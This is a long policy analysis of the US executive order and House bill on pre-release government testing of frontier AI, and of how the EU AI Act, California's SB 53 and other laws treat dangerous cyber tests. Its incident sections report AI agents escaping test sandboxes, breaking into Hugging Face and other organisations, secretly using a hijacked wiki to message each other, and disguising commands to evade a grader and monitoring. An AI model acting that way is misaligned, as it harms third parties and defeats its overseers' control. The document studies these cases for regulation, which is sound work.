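Under voluntary agreements, a developer decides whether and when a government tester sees its model. In June 2026 the White House ordered a more formal procedure for this testing, though developers can still ignore it. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, want to make a similar review compulsory.

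### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a ceremony for a similar policy because he worried it could weaken America's technological lead, according to O'Brien's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

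The order instructs federal agencies and places no duties on AI developers. It gave the Treasury, the Department of War (formerly Defense) and Homeland Security 60 days to set up the review. The Department of War acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence. Homeland Security acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The Commerce Department, whose centre already tests models, has only a consulting role.

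The departments first had to develop a classified process for measuring a model's hacking ability and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Coverage therefore depends on a model's hacking ability, not its size. The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. But the government can measure an unreleased model only if the developer cooperates.

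The departments also had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer and the government can then choose "trusted partners" that will get the model early, to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

This period lasts at most 30 days and comes before the developer shares the model with those other partners, not just before public release. If Anthropic had followed this procedure with Mythos Preview in April, the government could have had the model for a month before the partners in Project Glasswing received it.

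The order does not name the agency that will run the tests, and it attaches no consequences to the results. A developer may release a model on schedule even if the government's tests go badly.

One clause bars agencies from treating this part of the order as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Because testing is part of developing a model, the clause also seems to prevent agencies from using the framework to require permits for dangerous tests.

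However, Congress can still pass a licensing law, and agencies keep the powers that other laws give them. Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to require Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreigners access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Jordan Mills's *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (2026). The rule applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

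The department acted after researchers reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off worldwide. On 26 June the department exempted about 100 trusted companies and agencies from the limits on Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. *House AI kill switch bill unveiled OpenAI hack raises alarms*, a Politico article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, also mentions White House clampdowns on models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

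A developer deciding whether to join the voluntary framework therefore knows that the government can also compel developers. Lawyers have advised their clients accordingly. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but notes that it creates classified NSA benchmarks and a government-managed review period. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for 30 days of government access. It adds that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

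Rep. Josh Gottheimer, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that oversees the NSA, called the order a step in the right direction but objected from the start that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026).

### The August framework and the dispute over secrecy

A White House official said that the departments had finished the framework by the deadline and that talks on the next steps had begun (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House told Semafor that it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish the details.

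The public therefore knows the outline from the June order and a few facts from reporters. People familiar with the matter told Politico that the review would cover only US developers' top products and exempt cheaper AI software. An attacker can use a cheap or foreign model, so such a review would cover only part of the danger. The government can examine foreign models in other ways, as the US centre did when it assessed Kimi K3 with AISI.

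AI safety advocates object to the secrecy. According to Semafor, they argue that regulators do not use secret methods to approve medicines or test the safety of cars, and that a hidden process gives the public little reason to trust that the government can evaluate these models.

Semafor's columnist replies that there is not yet much to hide. He compares AI to the aircraft of the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of regulation and technical progress. Researchers do not fully understand how language models work, so he doubts that anyone can certify one as safe. He thinks the framework's real use is to give the US government early knowledge of new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private.

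The framework's test tasks should stay secret, because developers could train their models on published ones and attackers could learn from them. Those reasons do not apply to the number of models tested, the names of participating developers, or whether anyone released a model against the government's advice. The June order classifies only the benchmarking process and does not require the White House to keep the rest of the framework secret.

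The immaturity of the science is also a poor reason for secrecy. A published pass mark could give people false confidence, but immature methods need outside criticism. OpenAI and AISI got conflicting results when they tested how often Astra attacked systems outside its task. Outsiders could see this only because both published their results.

The argument from intelligence value is stronger, but it raises a different concern about the NSA, which spies on foreign networks and also helps protect American ones. If the agency learns that a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, it may want to use that ability before others do, while the people who run the vulnerable software would want an immediate warning. Outsiders cannot check how the agency balances these interests if the whole process is secret.

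### The American AI Security Act

Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would make the review a legal requirement. The two representatives formally introduced it on 10 November 2026, according to MeriTalk, though some news outlets gave the date of introduction as 18 September, when Gottheimer announced the bill.

The Commerce Department would write regulations for "covered foundation models", in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. A developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before first releasing it, and again before deploying it after a substantial modification. The developer would also have to hand over information about the model's training, safety tests and deployment plans.

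The NSA would examine whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. According to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, it would have 30 days, which the government could extend once by another 30. The developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations.

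This is close to a licence, because a developer that rejected a recommendation would normally have to keep the model off the market. But the bill would also let the developer deploy the model if the government missed the review deadline.

The deadline protects developers from an open-ended review. It also means a shortage of testers would weaken the review instead of delaying the release. The risk is greatest when several developers finish models at once. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, so under this bill the NSA would have had to examine both at about the same time. An agency in that position might rush its recommendations to avoid losing the chance to make them.

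Gottheimer told a Washington audience on 17 November that private evaluators can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. He is right about clearances for tests that use secret intelligence, but his point about capacity is less convincing because the government is short of testers too.

| | Framework under the June order | American AI Security Act |
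|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Compulsory, if Congress passes it |
| Covered models | Models above a classified threshold of hacking ability, as the NSA's director decides | "Covered foundation models" under Commerce Department regulations |
| Dangers examined | Hacking | Serious cyberattacks, and chemical, biological and radiological weapons |
| What the government sees | The model | The model, and information on training, safety tests and deployment plans |
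| Length of review | Up to 30 days | 30 days, plus a possible 30 |
| When it takes place | Before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners | Before first release, and before deployment after a substantial modification |
| Effect of the findings | None that binds the developer | The developer must generally carry out the NSA's recommendations |
| If the government is late | The developer may release | The developer may release |
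| Status in early December 2026 | Complete since August, details unpublished | Before two House committees |

### Earlier proposals and the Cantwell–Rounds letter

Members of Congress have proposed mandatory reviews before. In 2024 five senators from both parties proposed an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office inside the Commerce Department (Office of Sen. Maggie Hassan, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which would require the energy secretary to set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI.

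Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the argument over Hawley's bill. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal supported planning for extreme dangers, while the White House warned that heavy regulation could slow American companies in their competition with China. The fixed deadline in the American AI Security Act partly answers that objection by capping the time a company can lose to each review.

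Other bills stop short of requiring government approval. Mills reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 proposal would require third-party audits. The House Science Committee published an amended version of H.R. 9363 that would write voluntary evaluation agreements into law. This would make the current arrangement more durable, but developers could still refuse to take part.

OpenAI increased the pressure for mandatory testing before release when it admitted in July that its models had attacked Hugging Face. On 13 October Senators Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, and Mike Rounds, the Republican chairman of a subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to Michael Kratsios and Jay Clayton. Kratsios is the White House science and technology director, and Clayton is the director of national intelligence and chairs the White House's task force on "super intelligence".

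In a letter summarised in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, Senators Cantwell and Rounds ask the administration to speed up work on safety standards and give the US centre enough money and expertise. They also want the centre, the Energy Department and its national laboratories to be able to test models independently, with qualified private testers adding to that capacity. This would help under either the voluntary or the mandatory scheme, since a review is worth little if the reviewer cannot do the tests.

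The senators wrote that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which models escaped sandboxes, evaded monitoring or took "other unexpected actions". The last category is so broad that the total is a poor guide to how many incidents were serious.

None of these proposals had become law by early December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that no bill from the main bipartisan AI package had reached the House floor. The American AI Security Act will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to introduce it again.

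The next Congress may be more receptive. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily in their choice. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for government authority to halt the deployment of AI models that pose catastrophic risks. But Lau and colleagues also say it is unclear what form any legislation would take, and President Trump could veto a bill he opposes.

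### What a review of 30 or 60 days delays

Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 60 days and normally releases it immediately. The effect of a review depends on whether the developer can build the next model while the government examines the current one.

If a developer can start work on its next model before releasing the last one, it still releases a model every 60 days, but each one is older when the public gets it. If it has to wait for each release, perhaps because it needs the revenue or user feedback, it releases fewer models.

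| Length of review | Age of the newest public model, if work continues | Releases a year, if the developer waits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–60 days | About 6 |
| 30 days | 30–90 days | About 4 |
| 60 days | 60–120 days | About 3 |

If the review takes 60 days and the developer keeps working during it, each model reaches the public on the day the developer finishes its successor, so the public is always one model behind.

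AISI's time horizon for hacking tasks gives a rough idea of how much a delay affects the ability of released models. At the February doubling time of 4.7 months, a model released 30 days late has a horizon about 14 per cent shorter than the newest model the developer could have released. With a 60-day delay, the difference is about 25 per cent. Progress comes in jumps, so a particular delay could matter much more or hardly at all.

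A review may also overlap with work the developer has to do anyway. OpenAI warned on 7 August that Astra might have critical hacking ability, and it began releasing the model on 3 September. A 30-day government review starting on the day of the warning would have ended on 6 September, three days after the release. With the extension, Astra would have had to wait until 6 October. But OpenAI was still strengthening Astra's safeguards in August, so the government would have spent part of the review testing an unfinished version.

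Delaying a model's release holds back attackers who rely on the public product, but not those who use a foreign model, a model with openly available weights or a stolen one. The developer can also still use the model internally during the delay.

Delaying a model's release also delays defenders. If Mozilla had received Mythos Preview a month later, it would have fixed many Firefox bugs later, and anyone else who knew of one could have exploited it for longer. A delay that applies equally to everyone gives defenders no lead over attackers who use the same model, because defenders gain a lead only by getting the model first.

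The June order provides for trusted partners to get early access to models and directs CISA to help bring them to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It also creates a clearinghouse in which government and industry can share the work of finding flaws and distributing patches. However, the partners have to wait up to 30 days while only the government has access to the model. Giving selected defenders access during the review would use that time better, though each new user increases the chance that the model is stolen.

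The same problem could arise under the American AI Security Act. If giving a model to a few dozen defenders counts as a release, a programme like Project Glasswing would have to wait 30 or 60 days. If it does not count, a developer could share a dangerous model widely without waiting, by calling every recipient a partner. In his June statement, Gottheimer said he wanted developers to share dangerous models with critical infrastructure operators as well as the government before release. A rule that gave those operators early access, up to a fixed number, would avoid both outcomes.

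### What counts as a substantial modification

Developers change their models after release, so a law that covers only the first version would soon be outdated. But if every small change required a new review, a developer that updates its products weekly could hardly update them at all.

One way to draw the line is by the amount of additional training. The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification toward the threshold at which a model is covered (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026)). The draft that bill grew from would require transparency reports for new and substantially modified models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Developers only have to publish these reports, so a vague definition of substantial modification does less harm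 there than in a law that can delay a release.

Computing power is easy to measure, but a developer can make a model much more dangerous without training it further. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, failed at every test attack under ordinary access but succeeded in most of them with the access meant for authorised attack testers. Under a definition based only on training, Anthropic could give everyone that access without a review.

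If the definition covered every change to the safeguards, a late repair like the one OpenAI made to GPT-5.5's safeguards would restart the 30-day review, giving the developer a reason to leave the weakness in place. The regulations could exempt changes that only tighten safeguards and require a new review when a developer loosens them or the model's hacking score rises by a set amount. The developer would have to measure that score itself, so the NSA would need to check some of the results.

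### Models that the developer never plans to release

The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face would probably not have been reviewed under either scheme. The June order lets a developer ask the government about any model "under development", so OpenAI could have asked about this one, but it would not have had to. The framework also schedules government access before the developer shares a model with other partners, and OpenAI never intended to release the research model.

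The American AI Security Act would require a review before release or deployment. The Commerce Department might define deployment to include large-scale use inside a company, and the requirement would then cover some unreleased models. The research model could still have been exempt because only a few employees used it.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, was already on the market. If the bill had been law, the NSA would have reviewed the model before release and could have demanded better safeguards for the public version. But those safeguards were off during the July tests, so improving them would not have prevented the attack.

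The bill might have helped indirectly, because it would require developers to give the NSA information about training and safety tests. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May and June, and a reviewer who learned of them in time might have questioned the decision to continue. However, a reviewer assigned to judge a model's abilities may pay little attention to the network it runs on.

Either scheme also creates another place where a powerful model may run without safeguards. The June order calls for confidentiality, cybersecurity and protection against insiders when the government receives a model. These precautions guard mainly against theft and leaks, and the order does not mention keeping the model's own attacks inside the test environment. AISI's July accident happened during a government test, so a law that sends models to the NSA would also need to set rules for the NSA's tests.

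## What laws already in force require of testing

The American AI Security Act is only a bill, but frontier developers already have duties under other laws. The European Union's AI Act has applied to the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models since August 2025. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 specifies how a developer must isolate a cyber test. Whether the AI Act covers an accident during a test depends mainly on whether the model was already on the market, while coverage under SB 53 depends mainly on how much harm the model did.

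### The AI Act's duties and its exclusion for testing

The AI Act's strictest rules for models apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The dangers that developers of these models must address include cyber offence and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

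Article 55 gives the provider of such a model four duties:

- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that come from developing the model;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the European AI Office "without undue delay", a phrase quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*;
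- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that take place before the developer puts a model on the market or into service, so these duties do not cover every cyber test they would otherwise seem to. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this limit applies to a model that escapes from a supposedly contained test and acts on real systems.

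The two articles are hard to reconcile because developers do their most important cyber tests before release. One solution is to treat the duties as starting when the model reaches the market but covering its earlier development. On release day, the developer would have to show that it had evaluated the model and dealt with the risks. Until then, the AI Office would have little say in how the developer ran the tests. The duties would never apply to a model that never reached the market.

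The duty to provide cybersecurity also offers outsiders limited protection, because it is meant to protect the model from theft and sabotage. In July, Hugging Face needed protection from the models themselves. A duty to contain tests would have to come from the more general duty to mitigate the risks of development, for which Article 55 gives no technical detail.

### What the Code of Practice adds

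Some of the missing detail is in the Code of Practice, which outside experts drafted and the Commission endorsed in 2025. Developers can sign it to show how they will comply with the Act. Most leading Western developers have signed, but Meta has not, according to Euronews (2026). Meta still has the duties in Article 55. It has not accepted the Code's deadlines, even though one of its models also compromised an outside organisation during tests at Irregular.

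The Code's chapter on safety and security names cyber offence as one of four dangers that every signatory must assess. Cyber offence covers models that enable large, sophisticated attacks, for instance by finding vulnerabilities, writing exploits or reducing the skill an attacker needs. This description fits a criminal misusing a model better than a model attacking a company during a test. The second case is closer to loss of control, another of the four dangers, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down.

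Signatories promise to manage these dangers throughout a model's life, including before its release. They must also give the AI Office a report on each model they market, describing how they use it internally to develop or evaluate other models. This gives the AI Office some view of what happens inside the company, but the report comes with a model's release, so it may never cover a model the company keeps internal.

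The chapter lists sandboxes among the protections against a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to an outside computer. This is the closest the Code comes to a rule on containing tests. But a sandbox that prevents this copying can still let the model send attack commands to outside computers, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need to copy their weights there.

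The Code is more specific about reporting. A signatory must send a first report within a fixed number of days after learning that its model was involved in a serious incident.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
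| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The Code also covers near misses, which the Act does not mention. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) notes that near misses can require a signatory to reassess its whole safety framework if they suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. OpenAI, which signed the Code in 2025, had such a warning when its agents took control of the internal package service two days before it resumed cyber tests. The AI Office could reasonably ask what OpenAI reassessed in those two days, although the Code did not require it to report a near miss.

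### A breach by a model already on the market

Two models took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and the Act treats them differently. DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, notes that one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a released product available in Europe. The exclusion in Article 2 ends when a model reaches the market, so it should not cover OpenAI's July tests of GPT-5.6 Sol.

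OpenAI could object that it never sold the version it tested, which ran with reduced safeguards. This objection is weak because the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with its main training run and count the provider's later changes as part of the same model. Otherwise, a developer could escape the Act by switching off a filter before each dangerous test.

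OpenAI therefore had to mitigate the risks of GPT-5.6 Sol and report serious incidents involving it. Whether the attack was a "serious incident" under the Act is less clear. The definition, quoted in DLA Piper (2025), lists death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face kept running. The best arguments that the attack qualifies are that it seriously harmed Hugging Face's property, or that agents violated data protection rights by downloading a private file from a user's account.

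The Code makes the answer clearer for OpenAI because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately. The company seems to have met the five-day deadline. It confirmed its connection to the attack on 20 July, and the Commission said three days later that it had received OpenAI's notification, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*.

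Whether Anthropic met the five-day deadline is harder to judge. The company identified its three incidents on 24 July and published them on 30 July. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, in The Indian Express, quotes Commission officials confirming that both companies informed them before going public. But Anthropic could have informed them as late as 30 July, a day after the deadline.

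### A breach by a model that never reaches the market

The research model, which did most of the damage, is the harder case. Küsters, an expert at the think tank Centrum für Europäische Politik, argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model internally. Article 2 excludes such testing, and the duty to report incidents applies to providers of models on the market. Küsters considers the gap structural because developers run the most demanding tests before release.

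Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that OpenAI's accident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The reporting duty could apply because one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on the market. If OpenAI had run the same test with only the research model, the agents could have done almost the same damage, since METR estimates that about 95 per cent of those in the attack ran on that model. But OpenAI would have had a much stronger argument that it did not have to report to the AI Office. Anthropic's sixth bad run, in which an internal research model broke into an organisation's application, is a real example of such a case.

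In the Commission's view, the exclusion protects only some of these tests. One of its officials, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing. But the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. This reading has practical appeal because the exclusion would protect research only while it stayed contained.

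It is less persuasive as a reading of the text. The Act ties its duties to placing a model on the market, which means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business. A model that breaks into a company's servers affects the market, but nobody has supplied it to anyone. The exception for real-world testing also fits poorly, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, and OpenAI did not intend to hold a trial on Hugging Face's servers. A developer that deliberately gave a test open internet access, as AISI did, would find it harder to rely on the exclusion.

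The Commission has a better argument in recital 97, one of the explanatory passages that introduce the Act. Under it, the duties for models should not apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A test that exposes a stranger's private file arguably does affect those rights, so this exemption would not cover it. The Commission told MLex that internal use, including the kind of testing OpenAI and Anthropic did, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it, so OpenAI could still rely on the wording of Article 2.

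Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the Commission's plans, who said the incidents could also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this approach, since it requires providers to deal with risks that stem from development. OpenAI and Anthropic are providers because they have powerful models on the EU market, but it is unclear whether their duties extend to the development of a different model that they never sell.

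How OpenAI trained the research model could therefore affect how much the exclusion protects the company. If the model came from the same main training run as a model on the market, the Commission's guidelines suggest that the two are versions of one model, and the exclusion would offer little protection. If OpenAI trained it separately, its position would be stronger.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach is "not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Commission to clarify the exclusion soon, and thinks legislators would need to update the Act if the exclusion covered models that break out on their own. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that the Act cannot be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment. Uuk's position makes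 sense as policy, but until a court rules, a developer can read the Act more narrowly and withhold a report.

None of these readings makes the Act apply directly to an outside evaluator. Article 55 binds the provider of a model, so neither Irregular nor AISI owed the AI Office a report on an accident in its own test environment. Any duty would have fallen on the developer, which might not know what had happened. Anthropic, for example, found the three break-ins at Irregular only when it searched its records months after the first.

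### Which incidents companies have reported

Two other episodes at OpenAI show how uncertain the threshold is. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki. They used it for two months to exchange messages and wrote about 18,000 posts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. They stole nothing, and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. Outside researchers discovered the activity.

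Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident under the Act. The Next Web, relying on Reuters, reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed receiving an incident report in September but would not give its date. Ten days after Hennis described the same filing, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* listed the wiki among the incidents OpenAI had not reported. The Next Web's account is more specific because it names the spokesperson and quotes him on the report.

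Hennis doubts that the Act required OpenAI to report the wiki incident, because it does not clearly fit any of the harms in the definition. The Code makes it easier to report doubtful cases by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A company already embarrassed by its agents may also prefer to report more than it has to.

Independent researchers claim that in a third episode, in May, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, and looked for ways to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI says the agents performed harmless tasks and retrieved public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploitation. The company had filed no formal report by mid-September, according to a Commission spokesperson quoted by Euractiv. If OpenAI is right, there may have been nothing to report. But companies judge for themselves whether an incident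 is serious, even though they are the ones who would face questions about it.

### How the Commission has used its powers

The duties in Article 55 already applied during the July tests, but the Commission could not enforce them against model providers until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The companies could question whether the Commission may fine them for conduct in July, before it had these powers.

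A developer can also be fined for obstructing the Commission. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own". She added that the regulator can act against developers based in the United States.

Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, is more sceptical. He told MLex that the AI Office cannot restrict models on the European market and that its strongest power is the fine. The first claim goes too far, because Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the provider risks a fine if it ignores the request. But his doubt is justified for tests, because withdrawing models from the market does not affect a research model that was never on it.

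The Commission's first regulatory step was to send information requests to more than 30 AI companies around the world, as MLex reported in early September. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The AI Office asked about containment even though the lawyers still disagreed about its authority over tests.

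OpenAI and Anthropic had by then voluntarily given documents to the AI Office. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin cites. In October it was not public whether these were simple requests or binding decisions (Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*).

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. She admitted that it had learned of some cases from the press, and thought the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. That is a serious limitation for a law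 that relies on companies to report incidents.

KultureGeek reports that the replies arrived on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. The formal investigations had not opened by that date, although several news outlets had already called the requests an investigation.

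Opening the investigations would cause political trouble. President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and he threatened tariffs after the EU fined Google in July under a different law. But the investigations could produce the first official decision on whether the exclusion covers a test that has escaped its sandbox. If the companies challenged that decision, the EU's courts could settle the question.

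### California's SB 53

In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California adopted its own requirement that September with SB 53. The law's main duties apply to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

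SB 53 explicitly covers internal use, so it is clearer than the AI Act about models that never reach the market. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also review its safeguards before using a model extensively internally. About every three months, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

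SB 53 does not define internal use, but the ordinary meaning should include cyber tests that a developer runs on its own model. Giving a model to an outside firm such as Irregular for evaluation does not count as deployment under SB 53, so it does not trigger the reports that the law requires at release.

The main limit is the size of the harm. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control, both of which fit an escaped cyber test well. A developer that expects a test to cause only a modest break-in can leave the test out of the framework. That would be hard to justify for a test with tens of thousands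 of agents and no safeguards, because the developer has to consider what could happen as well as what usually does.

California's reporting duty is narrower still. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attack on Hugging Face probably did not cause enough harm to qualify, since nobody died or was injured and nothing suggests damage close to $1 billion. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so losing control of 1,200 agents was not enough by itself.

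Another part of the definition requires no injury and covers a model that uses deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The definition excepts tests designed to provoke such deception, but ExploitGym measures hacking ability, so the exception probably would not help OpenAI. The agents' attempts to disguise their commands might qualify, but OpenAI could argue that these were small trials aimed at an automatic grader, not at the company's staff or monitors. The California authorities could reply that the grader belonged to OpenAI and that the agents had also evaded the company's attempt to keep them apart. The question is open. There is even less basis for reporting the Anthropic cases at Irregular, because the models there did not deceive their developer.

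Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. He can seek them if a developer breaks its own published framework, but this helps little if the framework includes no commitment to isolate tests. A developer may lower its legal risk by committing to less. The attorney general's suit against OpenAI relies on nuisance law, which does not depend on SB 53's definition of an incident.

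The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. At OpenAI, on-call staff knew on 27 June that agents were misusing the network. An employee who disagreed with the decision to continue could have used this protection, but only with reasonable cause to believe that the danger was catastrophic.

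### New York, Illinois and California's laws on auditors

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it closely follows SB 53, including in how it covers internal use and sets a high threshold for incidents. Developers would therefore have to manage catastrophic risk from a harmful test, but usually would not have to report the test. The main difference is that developers will have 72 hours, rather than SB 53's 15 days, to report a critical safety incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

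A shorter deadline would not have brought the attack on Hugging Face to New York's attention if the attack did not meet the state's definition. In the EU, the Code's definition does include serious cyberattacks, but the Act may not cover the model.

The independent audits that start in January 2028 under Illinois's SB 315 will cover a cyber test only to the extent that the company's own safety plan does. An auditor using OpenAI's 2025 framework would have found little to object to in the isolation of the July tests. If OpenAI's plan contains the rules the company adopted after those tests, an auditor can check whether there were two layers of network isolation and whether the monitors were running. Outside auditors could thus verify a company's voluntary improvements under SB 315, as long as the company keeps them in its plan and federal law does not displace the state law.

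California also passed two laws on auditors in 2026. AB 1405 covers the registration and conduct of people who audit AI systems, and SB 813 covers independent organisations that verify the safety of AI models. Both address private evaluators' heavy dependence on developers for work and access. But better auditors make a cyber test safer only if someone asks them to inspect the test environment, and SB 53 does not require this. It only requires a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors.

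### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no law specifically on how developers test frontier models, and AISI depends on agreements with developers for access to the models. General laws on computer misuse and data protection still apply when a test reaches someone else's system, but they do not set out how a developer should contain the test.

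## Proposed rules for how dangerous tests are conducted

Computer misuse laws apply after a break-in, and SB 53 lets the developer choose its own precautions. A rule on testing would set some of those precautions in advance.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, proposes mandatory sandboxing and monitoring for tests likely to harm third parties. It wants the rule written without reference to a particular technology. Such a rule would not depend on a model's size or its developer's revenue. It could cover an outside evaluator like Irregular, a government institute like AISI, or someone testing self-spreading malware that involves no AI.

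Because the duty applies only when harm is "likely", a developer could avoid it by judging each run separately, unless the law required developers to judge the whole series. In Anthropic's tests, break-ins were so rare that the average run was unlikely to harm anyone, but the risk added up over thousands of runs.

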